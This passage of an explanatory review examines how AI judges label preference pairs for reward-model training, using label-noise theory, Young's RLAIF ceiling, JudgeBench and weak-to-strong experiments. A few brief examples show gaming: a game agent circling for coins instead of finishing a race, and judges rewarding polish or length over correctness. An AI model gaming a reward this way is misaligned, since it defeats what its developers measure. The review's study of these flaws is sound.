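The two methods also used different pairs, so Yang and colleagues ran a further test that bears more directly on the claimed limit. They had the judge relabel the same contrasting replies. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86–89% of comparisons, depending on the task. At 30 billion parameters, that advantage nearly disappeared for dialogue, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the judge's labels 64% of the time.

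This result would count against a ceiling on the policy if the constructed labels had been correct about outlines, but they were probably often wrong. A model told to write a dull outline may write a decent one, and a capable judge can notice. GPT-4's judgement also calls for some caution, because it preferred the standard RLAIF policy's outlines at the same scale by a similar margin, while human evaluators slightly favoured RLCD's.

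In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) made answers with a subtler flaw. They had a model alter the user's instruction, then write a good answer to the altered version. For the coat problem, the model might change both percentages to 20%. A clear, correct solution to that version would give 76.80 pounds, which is wrong for the original question.

The researchers built pairs for 20,582 prompts that called for reasoning and used them to train a judge, starting from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For each pair, the judge wrote up to 15 assessments. The researchers kept one that reached the labelled verdict and discarded the pair if none did. They trained the original model on these assessments, used the improved judge to write new ones, and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with human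 preference labels gave 87.0%.

Discarding pairs gives limited protection against bad labels. Suppose a label is wrong and the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time. In 15 independent attempts, the judge still has a 79% chance of picking the worse answer at least once. That verdict agrees with the wrong label, so the pair stays in the training set.

More generally, planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. The altered coat question trains a judge to notice that an answer uses the wrong percentages, but it doesn't include the natural mistake of thinking that equal percentages cancel out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up close comparisons to get more accurate labels.

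The evidence that this limits what a judge learns is indirect. Wang and colleagues trained a judge on bad answers they had asked a model to write, and it scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% when they altered the instructions instead. The faults may be too obvious when a model is asked for a bad answer.

### Judges trained on scored pairs

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train judges on pairs like these. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined both scoring methods, using 17,000 pairs with altered instructions and 5,000 maths pairs in which one answer did not match the key. The judge reasoned in writing and earned a reward of 1 for naming the labelled winner and 0 otherwise.

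Results are mixed on whether judges that improve on checkable pairs also improve elsewhere, as they should if the transfer claim holds generally. Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on PPE, a benchmark that separates checkable pairs from human votes. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on the checkable pairs but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the votes. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four percentage points on both. Perhaps the smaller model still had general weaknesses to correct, while the larger one mostly learned to verify answers.

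Wang and colleagues had seen a similar gap. Their judge gained 13 percentage points on RewardBench, but its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4 reached 79.1% on MT-Bench, so there may have been little room for improvement.

A judge's accuracy can fall on new pairs even when they can also be checked against ground truth. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed just by learning which model was better. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On maths problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge and training method. Some of that drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to find. But training on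 the newer answers improved accuracy on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points, so the judges had also learned patterns specific to the older answers. The judges were also less accurate on unfamiliar questions.

According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method scores only the judge's final verdict and gives every word of its reasoning the same credit. A judge that picks the right answer to the coat problem because it is shorter gets the same reward as one that does the sum. *JURIST* (2026), which trains a judge for code, determines the right verdict by running each candidate program against test cases, so any bug that the tests miss can make the wrong verdict look right.

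### Using a gold judge

A gold judge can label any pair, even if the task has no answer key, so it is useful for simulations, such as those of Liu and colleagues, that need many labels on open-ended tasks. The label shows only that the gold judge preferred one answer.

A gold judge's accuracy depends on its task. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether maths answers matched a known solution, then compared 1,000 of its decisions with human ones. Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When there is no known solution, a gold judge has to rely on its own knowledge and preferences, and researchers can check its decisions only against other opinions.

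Shared mistakes make this worse, because a judge that makes exactly the same errors as the gold judge always agrees with it and appears perfect, even if both are right on only 90% of pairs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

Outside information can improve a judge's labels, but they are still the judge's opinion rather than ground truth, even if that information includes a decisive fact. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) let GPT-4o consult a web search and a separate reward model before it ranked five answers to a text prompt. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers became a pair, and GPT-4o also decided whether the pair was good enough to keep.

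### Using the score of a game or control task

In a video game or a simulated robot task, the program can label a pair of recorded attempts at the same task. It adds up the reward at each step of each recording and labels the one with the higher total as better. Researchers can then have a judge label the same recordings without seeing the totals.

The label records exactly which of the two earned more points, but more points don't always mean better play. In a racing game that awards points for coins, a car that circles one corner collecting them can outscore a car that finishes the race. A score from a short clip also leaves out what happens after the clip ends. In chess, capturing a queen looks better than a quiet move unless it allows checkmate on the next turn, which only a score from the full game would take into account. Few of the tasks for which developers want AI feedback have a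 score at all.

### What each method can support

To support the ceiling claim, the ground-truth labels must be more accurate than the judge's labels on whatever the test measures. To support the transfer claim, the pairs must resemble the ones nobody can check. Meeting both requirements is hard because the methods with the most reliable labels cover the narrowest range of tasks.

| Method | What the label certifies | Support for the ceiling claim | Support for the transfer claim |
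|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer or running tests | The answer matches the key or passes the tests | Good for correctness on similar tasks, if the checker's errors are rare | Direct evidence about checkable tasks, weak evidence about taste, tone or advice |
| Building the pair | One answer came from a prompt or procedure meant to make it worse | Weak, since a capable judge can correct some of the labels | Covers open-ended prompts, but shows only that the judge detects planted flaws |
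| Using a gold judge | The gold judge preferred one answer | Good inside the simulation, for agreement with the gold judge | Covers any prompt, but shared biases can pass for accuracy |
| Using a game or control score | One attempt earned more points | Good for points in that task | Very weak outside similar tasks |

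## Why correct labels should set an upper limit

Correct labels should set an upper limit because a reward model can hardly learn more from wrong labels than from right ones. The argument still needs some care, because a reward model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Whether it does depends on which mistakes the judge makes and how many.

### From a judge's knowledge to a reward model

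The argument starts with the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Suppose X is a fact, Y is evidence about it, and somebody computes Z from Y without looking at X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells you about another. Let X be which of two answers is better, Y everything the judge has to go on, and Z its label. If nothing in the judge's training or in the two answers lets it work out that the coat costs 75 pounds, no prompt will put that fact into the label.

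A label can contain less information than the judge has. When both answers are equally likely to be better, a correct label carries one bit, while a label from a judge that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits.

This limits the label, and a result from *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) extends the limit to the reward model trained on it. The paper treats flawed training data as clean data that has passed through a process that adds errors. It shows that, with the same number of examples, the best performance any learning method can guarantee is never better on corrupted data than on clean data. This is because someone with the correct labels could always add the same errors on purpose and then use whatever method works best on the corrupted data.

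This is the strictest form of the ceiling claim, but it applies to the best possible learning methods, not to two runs of ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It also doesn't show how far below the ceiling a particular judge will fall. Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that the inequality can't be used to rank different kinds of corruption. Two judges that are both right 80% of the time can produce reward models 20 percentage points apart.

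### Random errors weaken the signal

Let p be the probability that an error-free labeller prefers answer A to answer B. When ground truth settles the matter, p is 1 or 0. Now suppose that a judge flips each label with probability e, regardless of what the answers contain. Labels for A come from correct A labels that survive and B labels that flip, so

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

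Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use the same formula for any task with two possible labels. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why it is good news:

observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

If e is 0.2, a fifth of the labels are wrong, so a true preference of 90% becomes 74% and one of 100% becomes 80%. The errors move the preference towards 50%, but it stays on the same side as long as e is below one half. A learner that works out which answer usually wins among similar pairs can therefore still recover the correct order.

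The learner has to be flexible enough to do this. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if it can represent any function and has unlimited data, the usual training losses, including the logistic loss used for reward models, lead to the same decisions with flipped labels as with clean ones. But they also restate a 2010 result about learners that can only draw a straight boundary through fixed features. For some datasets that such a learner could separate perfectly, any nonzero rate of random flips can reduce it to guessing.

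A reward model is this kind of learner if its developer freezes the language model and trains only the output layer. However, the datasets in the 2010 result are constructed worst cases, and van Rooyen and colleagues find that strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, protects most standard learners. Training the whole network also makes the reward model much more flexible, though it never has the unlimited flexibility assumed in the theorem.

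Random errors also cost data. Write +1 for a label that favours A and −1 for one that favours B. The average label is (1 − 2e)(2p − 1), so the errors shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e without reducing the scatter of the individual labels. Since averaging n labels reduces the scatter in proportion to 1/√n, it takes about

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels to make up for the weaker signal. That is 1.6 times as many pairs at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

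Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound with the same dependence on e. They study direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a policy straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a policy with d adjustable parameters and n pairs, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d/n).

To keep this bound constant as e rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof covers a simplified policy and a loss corrected for a known error rate, so this is a theoretical guide to how the number of pairs needed grows, not a measurement. In experiments with a fixed number of pairs and 10–30% of labels flipped, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the quality of standard DPO fell steadily as the share of flipped labels grew.

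A learner can recover the right order without discovering which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error rate for judging from a single label whether it was flipped, given the true reward gap d. If the prior chance of a flip is 50%, that rate is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), or 27% for a gap of 1. The reward model does better at ordering the answers because it combines evidence from many similar pairs.

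Some errors made by AI judges seem random. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports that 5–9% of evaluations by leading models contain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper attributes most of these cycles to random measurement error, though this depends on its own model of the noise. Averaging repeated judgments reduces only the part of this error that changes from one judgment to the next.

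### The scores change but the order survives

Random errors don't change the order of the answers, but Bradley–Terry no longer fits the labels exactly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Without errors, the log odds that the better answer wins are 1 for each neighbouring pair and 2 for the outer pair, so the two smaller values add up to the larger one. Flipping 20% of the labels changes the log odds to 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. No set of rewards can produce all three, because the two smaller values now add up to 1.14 rather than 0.99.

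If all three pairs are equally common, the best compromise puts the answers about 0.52 apart instead of 1. Their order doesn't change. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the order is what a reward model needs to get right. They call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two answers, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher learned reward. In symbols, with r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one,

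(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

This is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as rewards of 1.04, 0.52 and 0. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more sensitive, because it balances the size of each reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

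Sun and colleagues assume that labellers are right at least half the time on any pair, and more often when the gap in true reward is larger. They prove that a reward model which closely matches such labels will order most pairs correctly. The guarantee is rather loose. If both error parameters in the theorem are 0.05, the reward model must match 99.75% of the labels, and the labellers must be right more than 97% of the time on nearly every pair. The theorem then guarantees that the reward model orders a little under 75% of pairs correctly.

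No model can match 99.75% of fresh labels if a fifth of them are random flips, so this theorem applies only to nearly clean data. For a judge with a 20% error rate, the formula for the observed preference is the better argument. Order consistency is the reason not to worry much about the distorted scores.

Sun and colleagues also ran simulations that treated existing reward models' scores as the truth, with simulated annotators mislabelling between 5% and 38% of 40,000 pairs. They compared Bradley–Terry training with a classifier trained to predict whether each answer, taken separately, won or lost. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, while the classifier held up better at higher error rates.

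The simulated annotators chose the better answer with probability σ(β × gap), which is a Bradley–Terry model with every reward multiplied by β, so a poor Bradley–Terry fit can't explain the decline. With unlimited data, the method should have recovered the order at every error rate tested, so the decline probably reflects limited data or the small networks the researchers trained. Either way, how much random errors harm a reward model depends partly on how its developer trains it.

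### Systematic errors become part of the reward

Now suppose that the judge gives extra credit for some feature of an answer, such as polish:

judge's score = quality + b × polish.

If the judge picks between two answers according to the difference in these scores, its labels fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. A flexible reward model with unlimited data will learn exactly this sum, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons.

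In the coat example, suppose the terse, correct answer leads by 2 in quality and trails by 3 in polish, and b is 1. The judge then scores the wrong answer higher by 1, so it picks that answer 73% of the time. A reward model trained on a few hundred pairs like this might estimate the gap imprecisely. After a million pairs, its estimate will be precise, but it will still put the wrong answer ahead by 1.

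An unbiased judge would produce the same labels if polish really did improve answers by that amount. No training method can tell these two cases apart from the labels alone, so none can remove the term b × polish without other information. Van Rooyen and Williamson give the general version of this argument. If two different truths lead to the same corrupted data, and no single decision is best under both, some loss remains however much data the learner gets.

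The assumption that mistakes cancel out fails here. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd and illustrate it with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If everyone had guessed a tenth too low, the average would have been about 1,078 pounds, and a bigger crowd would only have estimated that wrong figure more precisely.

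Suppose two judges label maths pairs in which the polished answer is correct 80% of the time, and both are right on 80% of the pairs. The first judge makes mistakes at random, so it picks the correct answer 80% of the time whether or not that answer is the polished one. A reward model trained on these labels can approach 100% accuracy if it is able to check the sums. The second judge always picks the polished answer, so it is wrong on every pair where the other answer is correct. A reward model trained on its labels learns to prefer polish, and its accuracy stays at 80% however many pairs are added.

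Most real judges would fall somewhere in between. The table extends the example to judges that only lean towards polish. It assumes unlimited data, a flexible reward model, and mistakes that depend only on whether polish and correctness conflict.

| Judge | Accuracy when the polished answer is correct (80% of pairs) | Accuracy when the polished answer is wrong (20% of pairs) | Overall accuracy of the judge | Accuracy its reward model approaches |
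|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Leans slightly towards polish | 85% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Leans strongly towards polish | 90% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Always picks polish | 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Rarely errs unless polish misleads it | 97.5% | 45% | 87% | 80% |

With enough data, a reward model learns the label the judge gives most often for each kind of pair it can recognise. The judge therefore needs to be right more than half the time on each of those kinds. If the judge favours polished answers only slightly, the reward model still learns the correct order. If the bias is strong enough that the judge is usually wrong when polish is misleading, the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong.

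The judge in the last row is the most accurate of the five, but its reward model is less accurate than the judge itself. On the misleading pairs, the judge picks the correct answer only 45% of the time, so the reward model learns the incorrect majority verdict and gets all of them wrong. A developer who chose this judge, with 87% accuracy, over the judge that errs at random, with 80%, would get a worse reward model.

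Correct labels have the right majority for every kind of pair, so a reward model trained on them would approach 100% in every row. No judge in the table beats that, as the ceiling claim predicts, but two match it. When a judge is right more often than not on every kind of pair, a reward model trained on its labels needs more data, but its accuracy approaches the same limit as the data grow.

### Young's ceiling for models that judge themselves

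In some forms of RLAIF, the judge and the policy are copies of the same model. The data processing inequality then makes it puzzling that RLAIF works, because no new information about which answers are better seems to enter. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers an explanation and derives an upper limit from it. The paper is a single-author theoretical preprint with linear assumptions and no new experiments.

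Young's model begins with h, the list of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a prompt and an answer. It makes three assumptions:

- An answer's true safety is S = h·v\* + ε. The direction v\* captures the part of safety that the representation contains, and ε is the part that it leaves out.
- The policy starts with a preference for answers that score highly on h·w, where w is the direction it picked up from predicting text.
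- A constitution makes the judge compare answers by h·v_c, with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Different constitutions bring out different directions v_c.

Training on the judge's preferences changes the policy's direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. If λ is small and the representations vary equally in all directions, average safety improves exactly when v_c·v\* is positive, meaning that the constitution's direction agrees at least slightly with true values. The paper's abstract states a stronger condition, that the constitution's direction matches true values better than the policy's own direction does, but the theorem doesn't require this for a small step.

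In Young's two-dimensional example, where 1 means perfect agreement with true safety, the policy's direction starts at 0.10 and the constitution's is at 0.95. Training with λ equal to 1 moves the policy's direction to 0.63. The knowledge was in the representation from the start, but the policy hardly used it when writing. Training only moves information from judging to writing, so it doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality. Training with a bad constitution is just as effective, and one at −0.8 would take the policy to −0.40, making it actively favour unsafe answers.

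The ceiling depends on ρ, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the representation contains. Young's theorem puts the shortfall of any RLAIF policy, compared with one trained with direct access to true safety, at no less than

(1 − ρ)σ / √π,

where σ is the standard deviation of true safety across answers. The proof in the appendix actually covers a simpler case, the choice between two random answers. If safety follows a normal distribution, always picking the safer of two answers gains σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, over picking at random. A judge that can only see h·v\* gains ρ times as much, and the difference between the two is the formula above.

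Young extends this result to policies in general by citing "standard arguments" without setting them out, and that step needs more support. The same calculation for the best of ten answers gives a shortfall of 1.54(1 − ρ)σ, nearly three times as large. A heavy KL penalty, by contrast, could keep both policies so close to their starting point that the gap between them almost disappeared. The formula is best read as the average loss from one choice between two answers.

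To connect ρ with the accuracy figures that researchers usually report, one can use a standard result for normal distributions that is not part of the paper. If the judge always picks the answer with the higher value of h·v\*, then

pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81, and 90% to about 0.95. The 80% judge loses about 19% of the possible gain from choosing between two answers, and the 90% judge loses about 5%. These losses are small because, in this model, most of the mistakes are on pairs that are nearly tied. The coat pair is different, since an answer with the right price and one with the wrong price are far apart in quality. A judge that makes its mistakes on such pairs could lose much more at the same accuracy.

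The theorem compares RLAIF with direct access to true safety, not with a reward model trained on correct labels, so it doesn't quite prove the ceiling claim. If such a reward model used the same representation h, it couldn't learn ε either, because h contains no information about it, and it would have the same shortfall. Under the best constitution, the two kinds of label would then lead to the same result. Correct labels would have an advantage only if the constitution brought out the wrong direction, or if training on them changed the representation.

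Young treats the wrong direction as a separate limit. Even if the representation captured safety perfectly, there might be no wording that makes the judge use it. The model also fails for qualities where the best amount lies in the middle. This is a serious gap for feedback on style, because an answer can be too formal or too casual, so no single direction is always an improvement.

### When the ceiling claim applies

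The derivation depends on four conditions, and a comparison that breaks any of them can put AI labels ahead without contradicting the theory.

Correct labels set an upper limit when both sources label the same pairs, but a fixed budget buys far more AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison costs 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. Suppose that 67 cents bought a label that was always correct. An AI judge that errs at random on 20% of pairs needs 2.8 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, so replacing each correct label would cost about 17 cents. The judge would remain cheaper until its error rate reached about 35%. Van Rooyen and Williamson developed their theory for such decisions, and their rule for choosing data also weighs price against the damage done by errors. If the judge instead strongly favoured polished responses, its labels could not achieve the same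 accuracy at any price.

The inequality compares the best possible use of each set of labels, so a method designed for flawed labels can still beat a standard method trained on clean ones. Luo and colleagues report that their noise-aware version of DPO, trained with 10–30% of labels flipped, had a higher win rate than standard DPO trained on clean labels. Flawed labels can even help when the method stays the same. Error-free labels put no limit on reward gaps, which can make a reward model overconfident. If 20% of the labels are flipped, no pair on its own supports a gap of more than log 4, or about 1.39.

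Correct labels should set an upper limit only when the test measures what the labels record. If the labels record only whether a price is correct and the test measures clarity, a judge that considers clarity may do better than the labels. The limit also may not apply to a policy trained with the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun note that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail on the unusual answers that a policy produces when it is optimized for high scores.

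**Equally informative labels.** A ground-truth label usually gives only the winner. A judge can also say whether the winner is slightly better or far better, and this extra detail may help the reward model more than the judge's errors hurt it. Liu, Pan and colleagues compared simple win-or-lose labels with finer grades that matched the same true preference on average. With unlimited data, both lead to the same reward model. With limited data, finer grades reduce the risk of overfitting, and in their experiments they produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and new kinds of data. The comparison didn't include win-or-lose labels that are always correct, so the results don't show how many errors the extra detail would offset.

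Reducing the judge's grades to a choice of winner makes the comparison fairer, though the choices can still carry some extra information. If a judge errs more often on close pairs, its error rate over many similar pairs shows how close they are, which labels that are always correct can't show. This information does little to improve scores on a test of picking the better answer, so that kind of test is the fairest one for finding the upper limit.

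## How AI labels compare with ground-truth labels in experiments

The easiest way to compare AI labels with correct ones is to count a judge's mistakes on pairs with a known winner. This measures label accuracy but doesn't test whether ground-truth labels set a limit on the reward models trained with AI feedback. Many scores for judges are available, but they go out of date quickly. The best-known training experiments use another labeller, such as a small reward model or a crowd of people, instead of a prompted judge.

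### Judges on pairs with a known winner

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, the benchmark that Whitehouse and colleagues later used to test their J1 judges. For the part of PPE with checkable answers, the researchers took questions from five public tests and had four language models answer them, 32 times per question. Each test's own checker marked the answers right or wrong. They generally dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. From each prompt they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

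The table shows how often some of the judges and reward models picked the right answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labeller | Knowledge | Maths | Science | Code | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B (reward model) | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
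| Claude 3.5, Alpaca prompt | 66% | 63% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Baseline based on length | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

Even the best AI labeller was wrong on 31% of pairs. If those mistakes were random, a reward model would need about seven times as many labels as with a perfect labeller. But they are unlikely to be random, because accuracy varies so much by subject. Claude 3.5 was right on 86% of maths pairs and 54% of code pairs, so a reward model trained on its labels would learn a lot about maths and very little about code.

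The code column also shows that a judge's score can be a poor measure of its reasoning. The baseline scored 31% on code, presumably because it picks the longer answer and the correct programs were usually shorter. If so, a rule that always picked the shorter program would score about 69%, more than Claude 3.5 with either prompt.

Claude 3.5 gained nine points on average, and 23 in maths, when the judging prompt changed from Alpaca to Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer before it compares the two candidates. The gain suggests that judging maths answers well depends heavily on working out the solution.

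Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made harder pairs for *JudgeBench* by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and keeping only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They expected that a model which can't answer a question reliably would also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They also removed answers on which the automatic checker and a second language model disagreed, since a correct answer in an unusual format would otherwise count as wrong. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on code.

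Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance on these pairs. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it had written the wrong answers itself. The scoring was also strict, since each judge compared every pair in both orders and got no credit if its two verdicts conflicted. A judge that guessed at random would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, so a score just above 50% would still reflect some skill.

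A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers makes no difference and random guessing would score 50%. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the reward models in *JudgeBench* scored 59–64%. Part of any lead they had over prompted judges may come from this difference in scoring.

These scores are for 2024 models, so they don't show how large the gap is for a current judge. The gap had already narrowed by 2025, when the larger J1 judge reached 72.9% on PPE's checkable pairs.

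### When a judge can't answer the question

A judge is much better at grading answers to questions it can answer itself. This pattern matters for both claims, but average accuracy hides it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured it in *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied by GPT-4 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

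One of the finance questions is about how a two-year telephone lease starting in April 2023 affects a company's 2023 accounts. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in each of the next two years. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A judge that confuses an expense with a payment could accept $3,000 instead, even if it reads both candidate answers carefully.

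Six language models answered all the questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. After removing answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict, the researchers formed 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the models then acted as judges. Each judged with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference.

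The table shows their agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), where 0 means chance-level agreement. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
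| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second and the judge never declares a tie, accuracy is (1 + κ)/2. GPT-4o's κ of 0.78 then corresponds to 89% accuracy, and its κ of 0.30 to 65%. Phi 4 judged no better than chance on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

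Questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder, so difficulty could explain some of the drop. But the human reference raised GPT-4o's score from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same pairs, so the judge could read and compare the answers well enough when it had a correct answer to check them against.

The judge's own answer helped when it was right but usually hurt when it was wrong. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was shown its own wrong answer, presumably because that answer seemed to confirm candidates with the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues also tested references that people had edited to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.21 with a wrong one, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.69 with a human-written one. Because the last two figures are close, a reference's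 correctness seems to matter much more than who wrote it.

An AI judge given a correct reference answer can come close to the limit set by ground-truth labels, but only because its prompt contains the ground truth. Without a reference answer, its mistakes cluster on the questions it can't answer. More labels from the same judge won't remove these systematic errors if its usual verdict on such questions is wrong.

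The clustering also weakens the transfer claim, even between two sets of checkable questions. If a judge is right on 89% of pairs when it knows the answer and 65% when it doesn't, it would score about 87% on a test where it can answer nine questions in ten, but about 72% on a harder test where it can answer only three in ten. It isn't clear what "being able to answer" would mean for an open-ended task such as writing a letter of condolence, so the researchers left out MT-Bench's open-ended questions.

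### Training a model on weak labels and on correct ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests the ceiling more directly, because it compares trained models: a student that learned from a small supervisor's labels and a ceiling model that learned from ground truth. Burns and colleagues summarise the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 2 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10%. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100%.

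The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

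The ground truth in the reward modelling test was a private set of human preferences that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, so the ceiling was a limit on agreement with those labellers. A student model could have fallen short partly because it didn't learn the labellers' particular habits, which a small supervisor's labels would reflect poorly.

There is also good evidence that the students copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the wrong answers. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

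Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why this helps. For regression, where a model predicts a number, it proves that

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit,

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions remain from the labels it learned from. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student improves by the amount of its supervisor's output that it fails to reproduce.

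The inequality holds when the functions the student can represent form a convex region that contains the truth, and the supervisor's predictions are a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the truth and to the supervisor form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. The argument fails if the student can represent the supervisor's errors, because the supervisor's point is then inside the region and the misfit is zero. A preference for polish is easy to represent, so a strong reward model can easily copy it.

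#### A newer test with open models

Le and colleagues repeated the reward modelling test in 2026 on public preference data. They split each training set in half and trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then labelled the other half to train an 8-billion-parameter student. They also trained a ceiling model, with the same base as the student, on the original labels. For three datasets about helpfulness, they tested the models on new pairs from the same dataset and averaged the results over three runs.

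| Model family and dataset | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −88% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 173% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −89% |

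The percentages in the last column exaggerate small differences in accuracy because they are divided by the small gaps between teacher and ceiling models. Qwen's student scored 173% on Anthropic Helpful by beating the ceiling model by 0.2 points, where the ceiling model was only 0.3 points better than the teacher. Adding up the points before dividing is safer. Over these six cases and six more on harmlessness, the students improved on their teachers by an average of 1.2 points and the ceiling models by 2.2, so the students recovered a little over half of the gap.

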